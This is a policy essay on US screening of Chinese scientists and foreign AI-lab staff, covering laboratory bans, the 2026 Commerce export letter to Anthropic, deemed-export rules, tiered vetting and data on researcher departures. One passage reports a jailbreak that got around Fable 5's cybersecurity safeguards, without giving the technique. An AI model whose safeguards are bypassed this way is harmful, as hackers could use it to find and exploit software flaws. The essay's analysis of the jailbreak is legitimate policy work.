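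The lists can also grow until they differ little from a citizenship ban. If a list covers almost every university where a Chinese scientist could have studied or worked, a link to a listed university reveals little more about her than her citizenship does. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026) quotes a report that the science foundation's policy reaches nearly all Chinese research institutions. China Daily's *Pentagon list threatens US science edge* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has added some of China's most prominent universities to its own list. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, and the article quotes experts on the harm to American research.

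American universities have resisted the broadest proposals. The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, opposed the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research money to scientists with recent ties to a wide range of Chinese institutions. Congress left the act out of the defence law for fiscal 2026.

### What a ban would cost and what it would miss

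The Energy Department told Ambrose in 2024 that excluding Chinese citizens from all its laboratories would have "a significant impact", and it linked foreign scientists to America's economic competitiveness. The White House objected even to the narrower ban at the weapons laboratories, because that ban would limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on preventing the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also said existing checks were designed to keep visitors away from protected information. Both statements came from an administration defending its own screening, which is a reason for some caution. But Trump's Energy Department has not adopted a general ban either, although members of his party have asked for one.

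The 2,100 employees would be harder to replace than the visitors. Someone who comes for a week to use an X-ray source can send samples instead, as Los Alamos in effect already allows, but a staff scientist may be the person who keeps the machine working. Berkeley Lab's managers acknowledge that the current delays make it harder to compete for staff. Asian American groups and scientific societies fear that if the government treats Chinese scientists as suspects, even those whom no rule excludes may leave or stay away. They made this argument against reviving the China Initiative.

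The administration seems to want both to restrict foreign researchers and to recruit them. A White House science strategy published in August 2026 calls for "attracting and retaining top-tier global talent" in fields critical to national security (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*). Earlier that year, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory that also evaluates AI models, was considering new limits on foreign researchers. Its spokeswoman said the aim was to protect American science from theft and abuse, according to WIRED's *Major government research lab appears to be squeezing out foreign scientists*.

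A ban would not prevent hacking or the recruitment of Americans, and Chinese scientists could still read the papers the laboratories publish. The Energy Department's order exempts information that is already public or due for publication. Keeping people out protects more when the work is never published, as with weapons design. This supports the existing ban at the weapons sites more than it supports extending the ban to a laboratory whose researchers publish most of what they find.

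The Genesis Mission falls between the two, because it will combine open science with computing systems and data that the government may want to keep secret. The department could restrict access to those systems and data under the March order without excluding a Chinese chemist who studies batteries in another building. Whether officials can keep the open and restricted work separate will depend on how carefully they write the list of restricted technologies and whether counterintelligence staff have time to check applicants.

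## The 2026 export-control letter to Anthropic and the vetting of foreign staff

The Energy Department's access rules cover its own laboratories, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could use a single letter to cut off a private AI company's foreign employees from the models they worked on. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, so its foreign staff lost access along with its customers. Lutnick withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

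### Eighteen days in June

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it disabled the models worldwide. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times.

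Lutnick's letter used the legal term "foreign person", which excludes green-card holders and refugees. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which would include them. Under the letter's wording, a Chinese national with a green card could have kept using the models, but the worldwide shutdown made the difference irrelevant.

None of the published explanations for the letter concerned an employee. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, a researcher at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive passed the information to officials. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity work, so a jailbreak might have let hackers use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up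 only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (The State of AI, 2026) gives both accounts.

An American hacker could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Chinese one, so nationality was a poor measure of the danger. But export law lets the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access, not Americans'. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, thought the government wanted Anthropic to take the models down and had to cut off all foreigners to achieve that. If he is right, the foreign staff lost access as a side effect of the effort to get the models taken down. His comment appears in 董's *“Fable5下架”引发AI监管“武器化”猜测*, a Chinese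 summary of reporting by The Information.

The way Lutnick relaxed the rule supports that reading.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for Anthropic's foreign staff, or for listed partners and their foreign staff | No change |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

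For four days, a Chinese engineer at Anthropic could legally use the model with stronger hacking abilities but not the version Anthropic had restricted. An official who thought foreign employees were the main danger would be very unlikely to have chosen that sequence. The final letter expressly covered deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

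### An idea left out of the executive order

The letter alarmed other labs because some officials had already considered restrictions on foreign employees. Citing The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*, 董 writes that officials suggested limiting foreign employees' access to the most advanced models while the administration was drafting its June executive order on AI. The suggestion did not reach the final text. Khawam and Schnabel's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, 2026) describes it as a plan to bar foreign employees altogether and credits industry objections with stopping it.

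In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, stated in a court filing that Anthropic used many foreign nationals to build its models, and that this increased the risk from adversaries if those employees had to obey other countries' intelligence laws. Michael was defending the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its AI be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. His argument about foreign staff may be sincere, but it would also apply to OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Pentagon was in a dispute only with Anthropic.

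OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the company had argued strongly to the government that building AI takes the best people from all over the world. Its general counsel, Che Chang, told them not to co-ordinate a response with Anthropic or other labs, because of antitrust law, so the companies had to lobby separately even though they shared an interest in keeping their foreign staff.

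Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* predicted that applying the same rule to every lab would make advanced models unprofitable and perhaps illegal to develop. That is overstated, since a licence requirement is not a ban and Lutnick exempted Anthropic's staff from part of it within two weeks. The burden would still be heavy, because the Commerce Department normally requires a separate application for each foreign employee. Rahman's (2026) *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* reports that the government approved H-1B work visas for 219 people at Anthropic between fiscal 2021 and 2026. Some of them may have left or become permanent residents, and the figure omits everyone on other visas, but it suggests that one medium-sized lab would have to file hundreds of applications.

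### Was the letter lawful?

Commerce officials often use a private "is-informed" letter to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence, usually to stop a sale of chips or chipmaking machines to a named customer in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the use of such a letter familiar but the breadth of the one sent to Anthropic unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

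Lutnick relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. That risk seems remote in the case of an engineer from Canada working in San Francisco.

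The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export of the model. Its officials had taken the opposite view of cloud software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. The 2011 opinion concluded that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign IT workers who could access customers' controlled data, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. That opinion would be of limited help to a lab, because it reasoned that the data belonged to the customers and the cloud company was not exporting it, whereas Anthropic owns its models.

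Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's lawyers see the bill as a sign that legislators think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days after imposing it, so a court may never need to decide that question.

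Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He testified that the decision had no interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). Ordinary licence applications, however, are reviewed by the State, Defense and Energy departments. The government therefore has a more thorough process for deciding whether one Chinese engineer may see a chip design than the one it used to bar every foreign employee from a model.

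Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not share new models with the government voluntarily. Michael made the threat more openly, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Foreign employees could therefore lose access again because of a dispute unrelated to them.

### A deemed export, step by step

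The ordinary rules are narrower than the June letter. Take a Chinese national on a work visa whose lab wants her to test an unreleased model. The lab's lawyers would work through roughly these steps:

1. They establish her legal status. If she has a green card or refugee protection, the deemed-export rules do not apply to her.
2. They decide whether the work would show her technology or source code that the export rules cover.
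3. They check whether the lab would need a licence to send the same information to China.
4. If it would, they look for an exception. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals.
5. They apply for a licence in her name and include her CV, which officials assess for the risk that she will pass the technology on. The lab must keep her away from the controlled work until it has an answer.

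A release of controlled technology can occur when a foreign employee reads a colleague's screen or listens to an explanation in a meeting, even if no file is transferred.

The steps protect the information the government has chosen to control, which may differ from what the lab most wants to keep secret. An unpublished training method could be very valuable to a Chinese competitor without appearing on any control list. Khawam and Schnabel expect that most lab employees will never need to see or generate controlled information. If so, a lab can comply fully with the deemed-export rules while leaving many of its algorithmic secrets open to the whole research staff.

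AI complicates the second step. An aerospace company knows which drawings are in its files, but a model can produce controlled information that nobody at the lab has written down. Suppose the Chinese tester asks an unreleased model how to make a chemical weapon, to check whether the model is safe to make public. A correct and detailed answer may itself be controlled technology, which the lab releases to her as soon as she reads it. The danger is greater with internal models, which are often more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want labs to log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses, since a record of who opened which file would miss this kind of release.

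They argue that this happens answer by answer, so a model can produce controlled information even if the model itself is not controlled. That is a much more modest claim than Lutnick's, and it means a lab can look specifically for answers that contain controlled information.

### Why the arms rules are stricter

The Commerce Department's rules cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The State Department runs a separate set, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, for weapons and the technical data needed to make or use them. Commerce may grant a licence for a Chinese national, perhaps on condition that the employer monitors her work, but the State Department has a policy of refusing such licences.

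The two sets of rules also differ on who counts as Chinese. Commerce goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The arms regulations treat showing technical data to a foreign person as an export to every country whose citizenship that person holds or has ever held, so a Canadian citizen who used to be a Chinese national still counts as Chinese.

A lab cannot always predict which set of rules an answer will fall under. The same question about a drone's navigation might produce dual-use technology one time and arms data the next. Khawam and Schnabel conclude that labs may have to keep some employees out of work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, including certain biological and chemical tests. They would not exclude those employees from advanced models in general. This nationality-based exclusion is small, and the law gives labs little choice about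 it, but a Chinese-born safety researcher could lose the work that interests her most.

### Who would get which checks

Aerospace and chipmaking companies have for decades used technology control plans for foreign staff, which set out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security looks for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training and regular self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want every advanced lab with foreign staff who might access controlled information to have such a plan, and to match the depth of screening to the harm a person in each job could do.

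| What the employee can do | Checks proposed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | Immigration status and the government's lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or run tests for weapons or hacking abilities | A review of substantive contacts with certain countries |
| Move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a review of foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability |

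The term "substantive contacts" comes from the arms regulations and includes regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, and business or financial ties there. The provision that uses the term was written for foreign companies that receive American defence technology, and under it, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. The criteria for the most sensitive jobs come from the US government's guidelines for deciding security clearances.

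The scheme excludes far fewer people than a ban on Chinese citizens would, and it can flag a German engineer with heavy debts and a secret consulting contract. It is less suited to cases like Linwei Ding's, the one clear conviction so far. Ding didn't need access to unreleased models or weights to copy Google's documents, so he would probably have been in the group that gets only a status and list check. Khawam and Schnabel designed the scheme around export-controlled information, so a lab worried about trade secrets would need to add jobs like Ding's to the middle group and ask everyone in it about outside work.

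Their article repeats the doubtful figures from the relaunched MacroPolo site, but its proposal to match checks to access does not depend on them. The case for it would be the same if a tenth of the staff came from China.

### What employment law allows

A lab that wants to screen by nationality has to comply with two federal laws that protect different people. The Civil Rights Act's ban on national-origin discrimination protects workers on visas as well as Americans. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not by itself stop an employer from requiring US citizenship, unless the requirement is a means of discriminating by national origin. A lab that hired Indians and Canadians on work visas but rejected all Chinese applicants would be in a much weaker position than Farah, because it would be singling out one country.

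The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum, and green-card holders who apply for citizenship soon after they become eligible, but not workers on temporary visas. An employer may restrict a job to citizens when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but not out of general caution about China.

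The Justice Department applied this law to an export-control dispute in August 2023, when it sued SpaceX. It alleged that between 2018 and 2022 the company discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying and refused to consider them, wrongly claiming that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. Export law treats both groups like permanent residents, so SpaceX would not have needed licences for them. SpaceX challenged the constitutionality of the administrative court that was to hear the case, and a federal judge in Texas put the proceedings on hold. The department dropped the case in February 2025, after the change of administration, and no court ruled on the hiring allegations.

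The SpaceX case is therefore a warning to employers who misread export law, but a weak precedent. It also did not involve Chinese engineers on work visas, whom the citizenship rule does not protect. In a more ordinary case, General Motors paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle the department's claims that its export checks had led it to demand unnecessary documents from green-card holders. Even the status check that Khawam and Schnabel propose for everyone can break the law if a company does it carelessly.

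The Civil Rights Act has an exception for jobs that must meet security requirements under a federal programme. A lab's private vetting scheme does not obviously qualify. If a lab removed a naturalised American from a project because she was born in Shanghai, it would have trouble defending the decision even if her access had allowed her to transfer the model's weights.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act also requires an employer that commissions an investigative background report from an outside firm to tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers, get their written permission and offer them a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an employer should not show a job candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

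The right to a copy of the report lets an innocent person correct a mistake, though Lyons is right that a real spy could learn from it what investigators know. Even the FBI relied on false information in the case of Anming Hu, and a commercial background firm is unlikely to make fewer errors about names and employers in China. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. A narrower change could let the employer withhold sources and methods while still telling the person what the allegation is.

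### Help from the government

A week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump had offered a different solution in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence, joint security testing and help with personnel vetting. The 120 days ran out in early October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the partnerships as voluntary.

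Government agencies have information that a lab's human resources department cannot get, such as whether an applicant's supposed university employer is a cover for Chinese intelligence. Yanjun Xu, the intelligence officer who sought jet-engine secrets, used a university as cover. Khawam and Schnabel propose that the government keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation about access. This might also reduce the conflict with California's disclosure rules.

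That arrangement could be worse for the employee than an ordinary background check, because neither she nor the manager who took her off the project would see the evidence. A lab would also find it hard to ignore an unfavourable recommendation from an agency that could later require licences for its models. In practice, people might need government approval to work in AI, with no statute requiring it and no way to appeal a refusal.

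Anthropic's employees have particular reason to be wary, because one of the three helpers would be the department that cited the company's foreign staff as a risk in court. In its October filing for a share listing, Anthropic warned investors that the government might retaliate for its views on AI policy, including through "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list even remote risks in such filings, so the warning does not show that officials were planning anything, but it does suggest that the company would think hard before giving those officials a list of its foreign employees.

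### What the labs do now

In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of them could access model weights, and which jobs, if any, were closed to them. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), from Banks's office, lists all the questions and gives a deadline of 26 May for answers. The answers would fill the largest gap in the debate, although the companies may reply in confidence.

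The senators' question about jobs closed to PRC nationals is awkward for a company to answer. A lab could look careless to the senators if it had no such jobs, but listing some might amount to admitting discrimination, unless export rules required each restriction or the restriction applied only to people whom employment law does not protect. The senators asked about "PRC nationals" as a group, which includes green-card holders.

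They also cited Ding's conviction and his supposed wish to advance Chinese AI policy, evidence that weakened four months later when the judge acquitted him of espionage. According to a 2025 report they quoted, China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese as a matter of policy. If so, it would also target US citizens of Chinese descent, whom a count of Chinese nationals would miss. But targets are not necessarily likely recruits, and few US-born Americans of Chinese descent appear in Nowrasteh's data.

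Hiring figures show that the labs have become more worried about spies. Ma cites data from Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks people's jobs, on the number hired for counterintelligence work:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Both labs more than doubled their hiring in a year, but both were also growing quickly, so security staff may not make up a larger share of the workforce. The figures also do not separate new hires who monitor colleagues from those who watch for hackers.

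Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve monitoring its own staff, Constantin reports, citing the *Financial Times*. The company told the newspaper that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has also told investors that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that states or competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Identity checks on every applicant would address the first problem, and would work equally well on impostors of any nationality.

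In August 2025, OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security. Parts of its offices are behind turnstiles or inside "tented spaces". Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. According to one leaked list, half of that lab's researchers came from China. Meta seems to base entry to the building on whether people work on the project rather than where they come from.

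The public descriptions of vetting are too short to show whether Chinese researchers have to answer more questions than French ones or wait longer for access. A lab could publish its vetting questions and the number of people it has refused, broken down by legal status, without revealing anything useful to the Chinese government.

### When graded vetting becomes profiling

Khawam and Schnabel want contacts and conduct to decide who gets access, but for people from China, contacts are hard to separate from origin. A researcher who grew up in Nanjing probably calls her parents every week, flies home for the new year and may own part of a flat there. Under the arms-regulation test, these ordinary parts of her life would count as continuing contact with Chinese nationals, regular travel and a financial tie.

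Suppose 100 people at a lab test unreleased models, and 35 of them came from China. If 33 of those 35 have regular contact with relatives there, and three of the other 65 have comparable ties to a country of concern, the review would flag 36 people, 92% of them from China, even if the form had no question about birthplace. The lab would have spent a good deal of money on a list it could largely have compiled from the staff's university records.

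Advocates of restriction can reply that Beijing would apply pressure through relatives in China, so a review that finds such relatives measures the risk directly. It also covers naturalised Americans with parents in China, whom a ban on Chinese citizens would miss. This argument supports asking about relatives, but it is a poor reason to refuse access to people who have them, because the base rates that make a citizenship ban so wasteful apply here too.

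Whether the scheme amounts to profiling depends mostly on whom the lab asks and what it does with the answers. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign employees because export law focuses on them. If only foreign staff fill in the questionnaire, an American who is secretly negotiating with a competitor is not questioned. Asking everyone in a given job the same questions would cost more, but it would find more kinds of leaker and be easier to defend under the Civil Rights Act.

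The clearance guidelines need more adjustment than the proposal suggests. The government wrote them for people who are nearly all American citizens, few of whom have a foreign passport or a strong attachment to another country. A Chinese national has a Chinese passport by definition. Unless a lab drops or rewrites the "foreign preference" test, it would in effect penalize her for her citizenship.

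A family tie could instead lead to precautions that let the person keep her job, such as a second approver for any transfer of model weights, which a lab might reasonably require of everybody. Refusal would then need a more specific reason, such as a hidden employer or an unexplained payment. The review would have caught Ding's undeclared post in Beijing only if he had told the truth or somebody had checked, so a questionnaire can't replace logs.

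Continuous vetting also relies on the people it covers to report approaches by foreign officials. If officials in Nanjing visit a researcher's parents and ask about her work, she may be the only person in California who knows. She is more likely to tell her lab if it treats her report as a request for help than if colleagues have lost their projects after making similar reports.

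## What the United States loses when Chinese researchers leave or stay away

A researcher who loses a project because of a family tie may decide to leave the country and work for a Chinese competitor. People who warn about this often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the US government accused of being a Communist in 1950 and allowed to leave for China in 1955. He later led China's missile programme.

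### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-shen in older sources) came to the United States in 1935. He earned a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the US Army gave him the rank of colonel and sent him to Germany to question rocket engineers. In 1950 the Army revoked his security clearance. According to Caltech's *Qian Xuesen (Tsien Hsue-Shen)*, the case against him relied on a 1938 Communist Party document with his name on it and an immigration form in which he denied ever belonging to a group that advocated the violent overthrow of the government.

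Qian then prepared to travel to China. Customs officers seized the papers he was shipping there, which turned out to contain nothing classified. Immigration officials ordered his deportation, but the government forbade him to leave, hoping his knowledge would go out of date. He spent five years under surveillance and partial house arrest, teaching at Caltech without access to secret work, and wrote an influential textbook on control systems. In August 1955 the government let him go in exchange for American pilots whom China was holding. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep him in the country, called it "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

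Qian's case shows that driving out one scientist can help a rival a great deal. It also shows that barring someone from secret work may achieve little once they have the relevant skills. After five years without access to classified files, Qian was still valuable to Beijing because he understood rockets and could train other people to build them.

Qian's case doesn't show how often such losses happen. People remember him because he was exceptional. China had hardly anybody else who could do his job in 1955, whereas it now has tens of thousands of AI researchers. The Soviet Union gave China rockets to copy, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps later. An advocate of restriction could also draw the opposite lesson, that the United States should never have given him access to its rocket research, though the Army would then have gone without his wartime work.

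US officials later exaggerated what Qian took with him. In 1998 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a congressional committee that he had worked on the Titan missile and carried its technology to China. The committee accepted the claim without checking it. Aftergood (2008) reported in *Tsien Hsue-shen and the Secret of Time Travel* that Qian could not have worked on the Titan, because the government awarded the first development contract for it in October 1955, the month after he left.

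### Where 100 researchers were six years later

In December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up all 100 AI researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who had an undergraduate degree from China and were then studying or working at a US institution.

| Position in 2025 | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Working for a US company | 41 |
| Professor at a US university | 40 |
| Finishing a doctorate or doing postdoctoral research in the US | 6 |
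| At a Chinese company or university | 10 |
| At an institution in another country | 3 |

More than half of the 41 company employees worked for one of seven technology giants, including Google, Meta and Nvidia. Three of the 87 who stayed had founded start-ups in the United States. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Sheehan called America's success in keeping these people "honestly quite surprising". The six years included most of the China Initiative, new visa restrictions and the pandemic.

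Historically, about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term. A sample of 100 people is too small to show whether that rate has changed. Allowing for chance, the 87 out of 100 who stayed are consistent with a true stay rate between about 79% and 92%, but not with a mass exodus. If the 13 departures were spread evenly over six years, about 2.3% of the group left each year.

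The ten who went to China did unusually well. Of them, two founded start-ups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. The best known is Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI. He studied at Tsinghua University and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers on language models.

Sheehan and Zhuang write that Yang returned in 2023 to found Moonshot, but the Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) says he went back after finishing his doctorate in 2019, although Apple wanted to hire him and he could have had research posts at Stanford or MIT. Apple was willing to let him work from its Beijing office, according to 凤凰网's *彭博社：中国人才不再迷恋美国，AI天才们正成群结队回家* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg article. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled Yang saying he would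 regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't try to start his own company.

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which The Straits Times described as ranking alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $35 billion that summer. Yang's departure is probably the biggest loss to the United States in the sample, but neither account of his decision mentions fear of American investigators, so better treatment of Chinese scientists might not have kept him. Making it easier for new graduates to found companies in the United States might have had a better chance, though his supervisor's account does not suggest that visas were the obstacle either.

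### Why fewer come in the first place

Sheehan and Zhuang studied only people who were already in the United States in 2019, but they were more worried about those who never arrive. The best evidence on that group comes from comparing NeurIPS conference authors from three different years.

| Conference | Chinese-educated authors working in China | Chinese-educated authors working in the US |
|---|---|---|
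| NeurIPS 2019 | 37% | 56% |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 57% | about 38% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 69% | about 25% |

"Chinese-educated" here means having a first degree from China. The 2019 figures are from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the later figures for China are from 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), which draws on work by Damien Ma at the Carnegie Endowment. The last two figures for the United States are estimates. The 2025 figure, for example, is the share of all authors who worked in the United States (34%) multiplied by the Chinese-educated share of that group (about 42%), then divided by the Chinese-educated share of all authors (57%). The estimates could easily be off by several points, but the direction is clear. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that a separate count by The Economist also found nearly 70% of Chinese-educated authors in China in 2025.

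As a result, China now has more of these researchers working in it than the United States does. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that China's share of all authors rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. Google employed the most authors in 2022, but Peking University and Tsinghua now employ more than any other institution.

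The number of Chinese-educated researchers in the United States who publish at NeurIPS probably more than tripled between 2019 and 2025. Their share of all authors fell from about 16% to about 14%, but the number of accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 5,823. Some of that growth reflects a larger conference that is easier to get into, so the newcomers may not all be as strong as those who published in 2019. Even so, the United States is getting a smaller share of a much larger pool, which is a different problem from losing the researchers it already has.

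Most of the change happens early in a career. City AM reports that about three-fifths of the Chinese-educated authors in The Economist's count stayed in China for further study. For decades, a doctorate was the usual way for a Chinese researcher to reach an American lab, and most of those who came for one stayed. A student who does her doctorate in Beijing instead is not in the United States for an American company to hire when she graduates. Visa rules for students may therefore affect the labs' future staff more than anything the labs do for their current employees. Ma recommends that the government withdraw the 2020 proclamation that keeps out some Chinese graduate students.

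But the rise of Chinese AI would have kept more students at home under any American policy. Ma and his co-author Binyi Yang attribute the change both to jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter US visa rules, and their figures can't separate the two. Sheehan and Zhuang note that ten years ago, a Chinese student who wanted to do leading AI research had few places to do it in China. Now she can do it there in her own language and without a US visa interview.

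### Fear after the China Initiative

*Caught in the Crossfire*, published in 2023 by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and four colleagues, is the most cited research on how American investigations affected Chinese scientists. It reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending.

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States
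- 61% had thought about leaving the country
- 42% were afraid to conduct research
- 45% of those who had held federal grants said they would now avoid applying for them
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology

Departure figures don't include the research lost when scientists stay but are reluctant to apply for grants. A chemist who stays in Ohio but gives up federal funding, for fear that a mistake on a form will lead to prosecution, does less research. Given what happened to Anming Hu and Feng Tao, the fear was reasonable, even though the chance of prosecution for any one scientist was tiny.

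The Asian American Scholar Forum, which ran the survey, campaigned against the initiative, and worried scientists had more reason to respond, so the true shares may be lower. In a separate 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. Chinese engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang that customs officials had confiscated and searched their phones or laptops, or those of friends.

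Xie and his colleagues also counted departures by searching publication records for scientists with Chinese names who had started their careers in the United States and later gave an address abroad. Nearly 20,000 left between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose from 900 to 2,621, most steeply after 2018. The share who went to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from about half to two-thirds.

Xie's figures and Sheehan and Zhuang's finding can both be right, though Xie's look much worse. Xie's figures cover every field of science, and many of the people who left were early in their careers. They also count total departures, and the number of Chinese scientists in the United States grew during those years, so the chance that any one of them would leave rose by less than the total. AI also differed from other fields because American technology companies were offering AI researchers very high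 salaries, while a young biologist might wait years for a permanent post.

Thinking about leaving is also much more common than actually leaving. Of the scientists surveyed, 61% had considered leaving, while 13% of the AI researchers left over six years. The groups differ too much for an exact comparison, but anyone who treats the 61% as a forecast will overestimate the loss.

### Did the investigations reduce research?

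The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own inquiries into undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. By 2023 it had raised concerns with universities about 246 scientists, most of them Asian, and 103 of them had lost their jobs, according to the journal *Science*. Far more scientists had co-authors in China but had done nothing wrong, and they could wonder whether they would be investigated too.

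Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts, Ye Wang and Eddie Yang studied this larger group in a paper published in 2024, using the publication records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared American scientists who had worked with people in China before the investigations with those who had worked with people in other foreign countries. The basic calculation is:

effect = change in output of scientists with Chinese co-authors − change in output of scientists with other foreign co-authors

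The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a cut in the NIH budget. After 2018, scientists with Chinese co-authors became less productive relative to the others, and the measured drop was larger when the four researchers gave more weight to influential papers. It was also larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had collaborated more with China, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible.

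This is much better evidence than a rise in departures, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Anything that hurt collaboration with China more than collaboration with Germany or Japan would produce a similar result. The pandemic did so from early 2020, when the United States barred most foreigners who had recently been in China and Beijing closed its own borders. The China Initiative, the trade war and a rise in hostility towards Asians also fell in the same years. Some of the lost output may also have come from losing productive collaborators in China rather than from fear of the FBI.

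Xie's departure figures have the same problem, and there is no comparison group to help. Chinese universities were offering better posts and equipment, and many people go home for reasons that have little to do with security policy. 凤凰网 mentions a former MIT researcher who joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu because he and his wife had been living apart. It also cites a 2013 study which found that entrepreneurs in the United States with non-native accents were less likely to get funding than similar founders without them.

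### Two researchers called Yao Shunyu

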